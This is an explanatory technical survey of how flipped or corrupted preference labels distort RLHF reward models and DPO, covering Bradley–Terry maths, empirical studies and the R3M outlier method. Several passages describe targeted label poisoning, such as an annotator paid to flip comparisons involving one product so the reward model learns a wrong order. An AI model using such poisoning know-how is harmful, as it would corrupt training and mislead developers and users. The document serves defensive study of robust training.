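# Making learned reward models robust to corrupted preference data: sparse outlier models, multi-head uncertainty and robust DPO

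## How preference labels become a reward, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, answers and mark form a preference pair. A developer collects thousands of these pairs and fits a reward model to them, which is a network that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. In earlier work, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people chose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method from simulated locomotion and Atari games to present-day language models.

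Some preference labels are wrong because people misclick, get tired, guess, or favour longer answers regardless of content, and a few people may mislabel on purpose. Every method for protecting a reward from bad labels assumes something about how the errors arise, usually without much discussion, so it helps to distinguish the kinds of error from the start.

### From choices to a score

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In its original form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

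P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probability that one answer is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by 1, and 95% for one that leads by 3. So the model already predicts that some labels will go against the better answer, about one in 21 when its true lead is 3.

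Let the margin m be the score of the answer marked as preferred minus the score of the other. The recorded label then has probability σ(m), and fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.05 at a margin of +3, 0.69 at zero, and 3.05 at −3.

In the second stage the language model becomes a policy, a rule for choosing answers. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. That divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The penalty is there, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, to stop the policy from drifting to answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The best policy under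 this objective has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect on the optimal policy's odds. With β at 0.1, overrating one answer by 0.3 multiplies its odds against the alternatives by e³, about 20. Developers rarely train all the way to this optimum, but partial training shifts the odds in the same direction. If they train a policy too hard on an imperfect reward, its true quality falls while its score rises, which is called overoptimisation.

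Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference between their rewards. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. DPO trains the policy directly on −log σ(m), where m is now the difference between the two implicit rewards. The Bradley–Terry assumption and the loss are unchanged, so bad labels enter training in the same way. DPO also leaves developers no separate reward model to test before they train a policy.

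### How hard one label pulls

The slope of the loss shows how much influence a single pair has. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)·σ(−m), so

d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −σ(m)·σ(−m)/σ(m) = −σ(−m)

Gradient descent moves against the slope. Each pair thus pushes its own margin upwards with strength σ(−m), the pair weight.

Suppose the reward model already scores the better of two answers 3 points above the worse one. A correct label gives a margin of +3 and a weight of σ(−3) = 0.047, while a flipped label gives a margin of −3 and a weight of σ(3) = 0.953. The ratio is e³, so one flipped pair has as much weight as about twenty correct pairs with the same score gap.

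The weight measures a pair's pull on the margin, but how far the network's parameters move also depends on how strongly the margin responds to them. The imbalance between flipped and correct pairs builds up during training. A DPO policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all its implicit rewards are zero and every pair, correct or flipped, has weight 0.5. The correct labels outweigh the flipped ones at that point only because there are more of them. The weights of correct pairs fall and those of flipped pairs rise only once the model has learned the right order.

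When the label is right and the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, a large weight corrects the model. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of their method without the weight can make the language model degenerate. But a wrong score and a wrong label both produce a large negative margin, and nothing in the formula distinguishes them. A method that reduces the influence of pairs with large negative margins therefore has to assume that the label is wrong.

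### Four kinds of corruption

A label flip is a preference pair recorded in the reverse of its true order, and the flip rate ε is the share of such pairs. The rate alone is not very informative, because the effect of flips depends heavily on which pairs are flipped.

The simplest case is the random flip, where every pair has the same probability ε of being mislabelled, for example because an annotator means to click the left answer and hits the right one. The chance that the record favours answer 1 then becomes (1−ε)σ(r₁−r₂) + εσ(r₂−r₁), a mixture also used in corrected versions of DPO. The error rate never drops below ε, however large the gap in quality, whereas plain Bradley–Terry has no such floor. At a true lead of 6, plain Bradley–Terry gives about one wrong label in 400, and a flip rate of 5% raises that to about one in 19. The 2017 work on learning from comparisons already assumed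 a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which amounts to a 5% flip rate because half of random answers are right by chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which works with graded labels, models fatigue, misunderstanding and inattention similarly, by replacing the true label with a uniform draw from the scale.

Annotators can miss a reversed label. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on 50 online participants, who each compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that asking annotators to confirm their labels is a weak check. It does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page gave no side-by-side view and 40% of participants showed some awareness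 of the manipulation. Errors can also enter the data after the annotator has finished. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with labels from GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after release.

Human error is probably not uniform, though. It tends to be more common when two answers are nearly equal in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the 46 choices where they had first called one answer "much" better, and 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better. This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons from ten people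 it could easily be chance. Some of the mismatches may also not be reversals, since participants could call the answers about the same.

Errors of this kind arise if annotators follow σ(m/τ) instead of σ(m), with a temperature τ above 1. Labels on near ties become close to random, while labels on clear cases stay mostly right. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses noise of this form for labels that say which of two preference pairs is clearer. A Bradley–Terry model fit to enough such labels still ranks the answers correctly, but its scores shrink by a factor of τ. The individual flips can't be identified, because a wrong label looks just like a right one when the true margin is near zero. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several robust methods on simulated flips and concludes that flips on close calls "cannot be undone by any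 method". In the same experiments, its own method detected nearly all the flips when they fell on clear-cut comparisons.

Systematic corruption depends on the content of the answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips pairs selectively by answer length, so that the labels follow a "shorter is better" rule. More labels from the same source do not help, because they repeat the error. The reward model learns the bias as if it were a preference. Once it has, the biased labels have clearly positive margins and small weights, and the correct labels look like outliers.

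Real annotators can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Those with above-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency does not simply average out. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also ratings of single prompts, not choices within pairs, but they are still evidence against treating annotator noise as symmetric.

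Finally, an adversary may choose which labels to flip. An annotator paid by a drug company, for example, might label honestly except when one answer recommends the company's product, and then always mark that answer as better. The flip rate over the whole dataset could be tiny. There is less evidence on deliberate flips than on the other kinds, and one of the more explicit treatments comes from image segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel of a picture to a category. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) corrupts only near-tie comparisons, in one condition by answering them with a coin flip, which removes information, and in another by inverting every one, which supplies false information. The paper describes the inversion as adversarial and as an upper bound on any realistic annotator. That seems right for honest people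 who err on hard cases, but a saboteur has no reason to stay with near ties, since a flip gets the largest weight on clear pairs.

### Disagreement that is not error

Often a pair of answers has no true order for a label to get wrong, though all four kinds of corruption presuppose one. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators split over which answer was better without either side making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of individual labels in two datasets that keep several annotators' votes per pair. By their definition, which excludes mild splits, annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs by hand and traced most of the disagreement to length, format, complexity,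 taste or underspecified prompts. Errors in the answers, which one annotator may spot and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases, respectively. These shares are rough because the categories overlap and the researchers agreed only moderately when assigning them.

Reversing a label recovers what the annotator meant if the label was flipped, but deletes the annotator's view if it was an honest minority judgement. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly on pairs where people disagree as on pairs where they agree.

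Some raters have no opinion and answer only because they have to. Survey researchers call these responses non-attitudes, and they are neither flipped preferences nor minority views. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange of greetings, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They concede that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than rating abstract qualities, and that many preference labels probably reflect stable preferences.

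In a small test described in an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained in-house experts and external annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, choosing "better", "same" or "worse". The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. Counting only better-or-worse judgements, they agreed on 77% and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%.

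The same appendix reports 64% agreement between the experts and a GPT-4 annotator. The main text presents this as a drop in consistency from the 70%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 85 pairs for the AI test were deliberately chosen from cases that the experts and the external annotators had labelled inconsistently. On those pairs GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than with the external annotators (64% against 44%), which if anything counts in its favour.

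Later agreement figures vary with the task and with how much the data was cleaned beforehand. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% between human annotators on 300 sampled items, and above 90% between language models acting as annotators. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the samples, compared with 6% expected from random guessing, and all three differed on 8%, compared with 37.5%. Wu's participants matched the published labels of HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of dialogue preferences, only 56% of the time.

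*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is at the high end of agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team calculated this value after discarding outlying labels and the most disputed pairs. Such filtering removes honest disagreement along with mistakes, and it can raise kappa considerably. In the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same two steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and also dropping pairs whose average verdict was a tie raised it to 0.878.

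None of these numbers is a flip rate. If two annotators made independent errors at rate ε on questions with a right answer, they would agree with probability (1−ε)² + ε², and 80% agreement would imply an ε of about 11%. If they disagree only because their tastes differ, ε is zero. If they share a bias, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong, which is one reason to be cautious about the high agreement among language models.

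### Two kinds of uncertainty

Several of the methods use a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. HH-RLHF contains only English, so a reward model trained on it alone has no comparisons of Korean answers to learn from, and its scores for them are largely guesswork. A few thousand Korean pairs would fix much of that. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how, more generally, scarce feedback leads a reward model to assign inaccurate values to inputs unlike those in its training data.

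Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels or real disagreement among labelers. If half of all people prefer the long answer about necklaces and half prefer the short one, ten thousand more votes will help estimate the split more precisely, but people will still be evenly divided.

A single reward score cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A margin near zero may mean that the model has learned that people are divided (aleatoric), or that it has learned nothing about this sort of answer (epistemic). Random label flips increase aleatoric uncertainty. Systematic corruption may not increase either kind. If many corrupted labels consistently favour short answers, any uncertainty estimate based on those labels will be the same as if there were plentiful data on a question that people agree about.

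## What flipped labels do to an ordinary reward model

With random flips at a rate ε, the record favours answer 1 with probability (1−ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), where m is now its true lead over answer 2. Because σ(−m) = 1−σ(m), this simplifies to

P(record favours answer 1) = ε + (1−2ε)σ(m)

Flipping labels with probability ε multiplies each preference probability's distance from one half by 1−2ε. If ε is below one half, a probability above one half stays above it, so the better answer still wins most of its comparisons. If ε is exactly one half, either answer is equally likely to win, and if ε is higher, the worse answer wins more often.

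### The order survives but the margin shrinks

An ordinary reward model has no parameter for flips. Given enough data it fits the recorded probabilities as if they were the true ones, so its margin settles at their log-odds:

m′ = log[((1−ε)eᵐ + ε) / (εeᵐ + 1−ε)]

With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference probability of 0.95 is recorded as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77, and the margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21. The recorded probability never exceeds 0.8, so no fitted margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. For a flip rate of ε, the ceiling is log((1−ε)/ε).

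| True margin | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 6.00 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

If every margin shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by retuning β, since halving all rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. The ceiling is harder to compensate for because it shrinks large margins more than small ones. At 20% flips, true margins of 2.94 and 6 are learned as 1.21 and 1.38, so training barely favours an excellent answer over a good one.

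Label flips preserve the order of answers that annotators compare directly, but they can reverse the order of answers linked only through other comparisons. Suppose answer A truly leads C by 6, B leads D by 2.5, and D leads C by 2.5, so A leads B by 1. With 20% flips, the first gap shrinks to 1.38 and the other two to 1.12 each. If these are the only comparisons, the fitted scores put B 2.25 above C but A only 1.38 above C, so B ranks above A. This can't happen when annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, because the fitted order then follows each answer's total number of wins. Real preference data are far from balanced in this way, and it isn't clear how often such reversals occur.

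*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect the right order. It proves that a model whose ordering agrees closely enough with the annotations will, with high probability, also match the true reward's ordering, a goal the paper calls order consistency. The right order is enough for methods that sample several answers and keep the best, even if the model's probabilities are badly off.

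Flips also make each label less informative. Even an analyst who knew the flip rate ε would need 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels to estimate the margin of an evenly matched pair with the same precision. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.95, the factor at 20% flips is about ten.

The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* separate the effect of flipped labels on the scale of the fitted weights from the effect on their direction. Each score is a weighted sum of features, so plain DPO amounts to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Averaged over random flip rates from 10% to 40%, the relative error in the fitted weights was 0.632, compared with 0.162 for a fit to the correct labels. A correction for the overall flip rate reduced the error to 0.406. But the angle between the fitted and true weights stayed at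 0.383, so the correction had restored only the scale. The angle was 0.150 with correct labels, and much of that difference is presumably because flipping makes the labels less informative.

### Swapped labels in trained reward models

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The paper concludes that flips make a reward model less certain before they reverse its predictions, as the formula suggests.

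The share of peak accuracy understates the damage, though, because random guessing gets half of all pairs right. If a model's clean accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of the peak, and keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of only 55%.

Wu measured margins as well as accuracy. He randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. He trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) as reward models for one pass over the data. The average test margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then dropped to chance at 50%. Its accuracy had therefore fallen by only one or two points when its margin had halved.

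The formula explains DeBERTa's result better than Gemma's. Swapping a fraction ε of the labels reduces every margin to at most 1−2ε times its original size, so a model that fits its label probabilities exactly should lose half its margin by 25% swaps at the latest. This holds even if the original labels already contain random flips. Gemma's estimated halving point is 32.6%, which is above that limit. The model may not have reached an exact fit in a single pass, or the estimate may be off because Wu found the halving points by fitting a sigmoid curve to only five swap rates.

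On HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy, whereas their 350-million and 1-billion models kept 88.6% and 90.1%. These results don't support a simple rule that larger models tolerate more corruption, although Wu suggests that they may.

Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in ranking. With 10% of labels swapped, Wu's models ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the models trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, even on identical labels.

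The paper also reports that models trained on corrupted labels rely more on answer length, with the correlation between length and reward growing from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.39 at 50% swaps. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures linear association, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. The rise up to 30% suggests a real shift towards a superficial cue. The 0.39 is harder to interpret, because labels are random at 50% swaps and a model can't learn a preference for long answers from random labels.

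To see whether these effects change the answers a system would give, Wu tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the clean reward model scored the answers that each corrupted model picked. Picking with the clean model gained 0.335 points over random choice. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50%. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the corrupted models must have ranked the answers differently, and shrunken margins can't explain the loss. The size of the loss is less certain, because the clean model also scored its own picks. Wu stresses that the top score from every corrupted model rose as N grew, but this would happen even with random scores, since the maximum of a larger sample is higher on average.

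Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or those with the smallest (the close calls). Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close calls nearly destroyed it in both architectures. This is puzzling because a simple linear reward model would show the opposite pattern. Clear pairs carry most of the information about what makes an answer better, and they get the largest weights in training when flipped. Until someone repeats or explains the result, it is weak evidence that errors on close calls do the most harm. The experiment also doesn't imitate tired annotators, who would get some close calls right, because Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group.

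### What a noise percentage counts

Two other 2026 papers report good tolerance of what look like very high noise rates, but neither percentage is a random flip rate as the formula defines it.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random draws from their seven-level scale, then trained its own reward model for graded labels, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on the result. Accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them redrawn, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all. A random draw reverses a non-tied label three times in seven and turns it into a tie one time in seven, so redrawing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of them, and redrawing half reverses about 21%.

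The paper describes performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline. This is true on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but not clearly true on RewardBench, where accuracy fell by 3.9 points. That drop may be within the variation between training runs, since in a parallel test with labels shifted by one level, RewardBench accuracy was higher with all the labels shifted (0.846) than with three quarters of them shifted (0.808). The paper's model learns thresholds between the seven levels, so its tolerance may not carry over to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *PaTaRM* (2025), which proposes a different reward model, retrained an ordinary one on randomly flipped labels and found that its best RewardBench performance declined steadily and eventually collapsed to chance.

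Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of training comparisons, M. Instead of human labels, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. With noiseless labels, the best achievable gain, as scored by the large model, rose roughly in line with √(log M). The same curve still fitted well when noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest model with best-of-N selection, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance without noise and 95.1% with it.

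Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, with probability σ(m), where m was the difference between the large model's scores. A third of the labels may have been wrong, but most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. An ordinary reward model assumes exactly this kind of noise, so with enough data its margins don't shrink. By contrast, uniform random flips at a rate of 33.6% would cap every margin at 0.68. The quality of the fit shows only that gains kept the same pattern of growth, and the noisy curve could still lie well below the noiseless one. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern appears clearly.

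### Why held-out accuracy is a poor alarm

Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, and random flips mostly don't change that. Even with a clean test set as large as Wu's, sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the 0.9-point drop at 10% corruption is easy to miss. Wu could detect 10% corruption reliably by comparing five corrupted models with five clean ones, and a pair-by-pair comparison of one corrupted model with one clean model detected it 64% of the time. These tests are more sensitive, but they need a clean model, which a developer who suspects the labels doesn't have.

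Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, can be misleading too. On UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. If the clean model was overconfident, flips would improve its calibration by making it less confident. A developer can't rely on the average margin alone either, because it also depends on the loss function and the length of training.

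The test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. If 20% of the labels in each set are flipped at random, a model that is right on 90% of pairs matches only 74% of the test labels. A developer without clean labels could easily take the 74% as a sign that the task is hard or that people disagree.

This tolerance doesn't extend to systematic corruption. The formula requires ε to be below one half for each kind of pair, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. If annotators reverse every comparison involving a certain product, and these make up 5% of the data, the average flip rate is 5% but the rate among those comparisons is 100%. The reward model then learns the wrong order for that product, and an attacker can aim for this result.

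*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Plain DPO's angle error was 0.591, compared with 0.383 under random flips over the same range of flip rates. Correcting for the overall flip rate left it at 0.592. *Beyond Binary Preferences* doesn't test this kind of error, even in its 100% condition for shifted labels. Although the paper calls its shifts systematic, each label moves up or down a level at random, so the errors largely cancel, and no shift reverses which answer is preferred. The length-dependent flips in *Learning Where It Matters* are closer to this kind of error.

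Choosing between models by held-out accuracy can favor one that has learned systematic labeling errors, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. Suppose annotators reverse every label in a category that makes up 10% of both the training and test data. In the ideal case, a model that learned the reversal would score 100% on the annotators' test labels and 90% on correct labels, while a model that resisted it would score 90% on the annotators' labels and 100% on correct ones.

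## Treating bad labels as sparse outliers

An ordinary reward model can fit a label that contradicts its scores only by changing those scores. An outlier model can instead treat the label as an exception and leave the scores unchanged. Training penalizes each exception, since otherwise the model could treat every label as one.

*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) applies this idea to logistic regression, the standard model for outcomes with two classes. It gives every data point its own shift parameter, which can move the point along the logistic curve and change its class if necessary, and keeps most of the shifts at zero. In experiments on finding names in text, this method performed significantly better than standard logistic regression when the annotations contained errors.

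Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on score differences, so the idea carries over directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) applies it to reward models and to DPO in a method called R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF).

### A correction for each pair

R3M adds a correction δ to the margin of each preference pair, so that

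P(recorded label) = σ(m + δ)

When δ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If a flipped pair has a margin of −3, the ordinary model gives its label a probability of 0.047. Setting δ to 6 raises that probability to 0.953 without changing either score.

If corrections were free, the model could fit any dataset perfectly and learn nothing about answers. R3M therefore charges λ for each unit of correction, with λ between 0 and 1, and the loss for one pair becomes

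−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

The penalty on the absolute value, known as an ℓ1 penalty, makes many corrections exactly zero, whereas a penalty on the square would spread small corrections over all the pairs. This suits the method's main assumption that corruption is sparse, affecting only a small fraction of the labels. Bukharin and colleagues treat the true corrections as fixed, arbitrary numbers, which a malicious annotator could have chosen.

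The best δ for a given margin has a closed form. Raising δ slightly lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−(m+δ)) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. It pays to keep raising δ until the two rates are equal, which happens when m + δ reaches log(1/λ − 1). If the margin is already above that value, the best correction is zero. So

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

A negative δ would make the recorded label less likely and also incur the penalty, so it never occurs.

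Training alternates between computing δ for each pair in the batch from the current scores and taking a gradient step on the reward model with δ held fixed. The extra computation is negligible. In the DPO version, R3M-DPO, m is the difference between the two implicit rewards and the rest stays the same.

### A cap on the pair weight

Since the best δ depends only on m, it can be eliminated from the loss. Write T for the threshold log(1/λ − 1). Above T, δ is zero and the loss is the ordinary one. Below T, m + δ always equals T, so the first term is constant at −log(1−λ) and the penalty is λ(T − m). The result is

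loss = −log σ(m) if m ≥ T

loss = −log(1−λ) + λ(T − m) if m < T

The curve turns into a straight line of slope −λ at the threshold, with no jump or kink. The pair weight is therefore

min(σ(−m), λ)

The alternating procedure gives this weight because a gradient step with δ held fixed has weight σ(−(m+δ)), which equals λ whenever δ is positive. A developer could therefore get the same training run by capping the pair weights at λ, without computing δ.

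With λ = 0.1, the threshold is log 9, or 2.20. The weight of a flipped pair at a margin of −3 drops from 0.953 to 0.1, while the weight of a correct pair at +3 stays at 0.047. The flipped pair therefore has as much weight as about two such correct pairs, compared with about twenty under the ordinary loss.

| Margin | Ordinary weight | λ = 0.8 (T = −1.39) | λ = 0.5 (T = 0) | λ = 0.1 (T = 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
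| −6 | 0.998 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The cap also applies to correct pairs. With λ = 0.1, the weight of a correct pair with a margin of 1 drops from 0.269 to 0.1. If the model ranks a correct pair in the wrong order by 3 points, that pair loses as much weight as a flipped one. This could slow learning about rare topics, where the model's order is more likely to be wrong and few other pairs can correct it.

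Because σ(T) = 1 − λ, δ is positive exactly when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 1 − λ, so a positive δ doesn't prove that the label is wrong. With λ = 0.1, δ is positive for every label the model is less than 90% sure of, which in DPO includes the whole dataset at the start of training. A high λ flags fewer pairs, but it would still flag some in data without corruption. If 90% of people prefer one of two answers, one label in ten favours the other. An accurate model gives those minority labels a probability of 0.1, so λ = 0.8 flags all of them.

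The cap limits a flipped pair's weight to λ, but the pair keeps that weight however negative its margin becomes. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) aims for a stronger property, which statisticians call redescending, where a flipped pair's influence approaches zero as the pair becomes more extreme. Its method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence underlying DPO's loss with a more robust measure, and the paper reports that none of the other losses it analysed has this property. Trimmed likelihood removes the influence of the least likely pairs more abruptly, by dropping them from training.

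If a model has confidently learned a wrong order, the correct labels have very negative margins, and a redescending loss would remove their influence on training. R3M's loss is convex in the margin, so labels that contradict the model always keep some influence.

### The cap under random flips

Flips that hit 20% of labels at random are not sparse, so it is worth working out what the capped loss does with them. Take a pair of answers that annotators have compared many times, and let q be the share of recorded labels that favour the better one. The fitted margin settles where the labels on the two sides pull equally hard:

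q · min(σ(−m), λ) = (1−q) · min(σ(m), λ)

If q is between one half and λ, neither side reaches the cap, and the fit is the same as under the ordinary loss. If q is above both one half and λ, the cap holds back the opposing labels, and the solution is

m = log(q / (λ(1−q)) − 1)

In the earlier example with 20% flips, q is 0.77 and the ordinary loss gives a margin of 1.21, while the true margin is 2.94. A cap of 0.8 or higher has no effect on any pair, because no recorded probability exceeds 0.8 at this flip rate. Setting λ = 0.5 raises the margin to 1.74, which is still too low, and λ = 0.1 raises it to 3.48, which is too high.

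Low caps distort near ties much more. Suppose the labels are clean and 55% of people prefer one answer, so the true margin is 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the fitted margin is 2.42, as if 92% preferred it. Any majority, however slim, pushes the fitted margin past the threshold of 2.20. The distortion may be smaller in a real reward model, where pairs share parameters and constrain one another. But a model trained with a low λ should still be expected to exaggerate weak preferences, and policy training then exaggerates them further because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward.

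No single λ corrects for random flips on all pairs. Label smoothing and the unbiased losses developed for DPO handle random flips more directly, because they include an overall flip rate in the loss. A cap should help most when a few labels strongly contradict an order that many other pairs support.

### What the theorem proves

Bukharin and colleagues claim in their abstract that R3M can consistently learn the true reward and identify outliers, provided the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. This claim is based on Theorem 4.4, which concerns single-turn tasks with a finite set of prompts and answers, where every prompt-answer combination has its own score.

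The theorem has two assumptions. At most s of the n pairs have a nonzero true correction, and no correction exceeds a constant C in size. The true scores sum to zero, and the sum of their squares stays below a constant B. Then, with λ = 1/n, the following holds with high probability:

(mean squared error of the margins) + (mean squared error of the corrections) ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀·|S||A|/n)

Both averages are over the training pairs. The table has |S||A| entries, C₀ is a constant, and γ depends only on B and C. The first term in the bracket is the error added by corrupted labels, and the second is the usual error of a reward model trained on clean labels. If s is no larger than |S||A|, the bound has the same order as for clean data.

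The bound goes to zero only if the share of corrupted labels, s/n, shrinks to zero as n grows, as it does when the number of outliers grows like the square root of n. If a fixed 20% of labels are corrupted, 4s/n stays at 0.8 however many pairs the developer collects. The theorem is therefore not useful for random flips at a constant rate or for an adversary who controls a constant share of the labels.

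The constant in front is also very large. It grows with the largest possible corrected margin, and if margins can reach 3 and corrections 6, as in the flipped pair above, 4/γ² is about 260 million. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so the theorem is better read as describing the rate at which the error shrinks.

The choice λ = 1/n is a more serious problem. The theorem's objective is

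−(1/n) Σ log P(recorded label) + λ Σ|δ|

The objective averages the negative log-likelihood over the n pairs but sums the penalty. Raising one δ lowers the averaged term at a rate of σ(−(m+δ))/n, which is always below 1/n, and raises the penalty at a rate of λ = 1/n. Raising any δ above zero therefore increases the objective, so every estimated δ is zero.

This also follows from the formula for the threshold. The training algorithm doesn't divide the loss per pair by n, so the theorem's λ of 1/n corresponds to λ = 1 in the algorithm. As λ approaches 1, log(1/λ − 1) goes to minus infinity, so at λ = 1 no margin is low enough to trigger a correction. The cap on the pair weight is then 1, which the ordinary weight never reaches.

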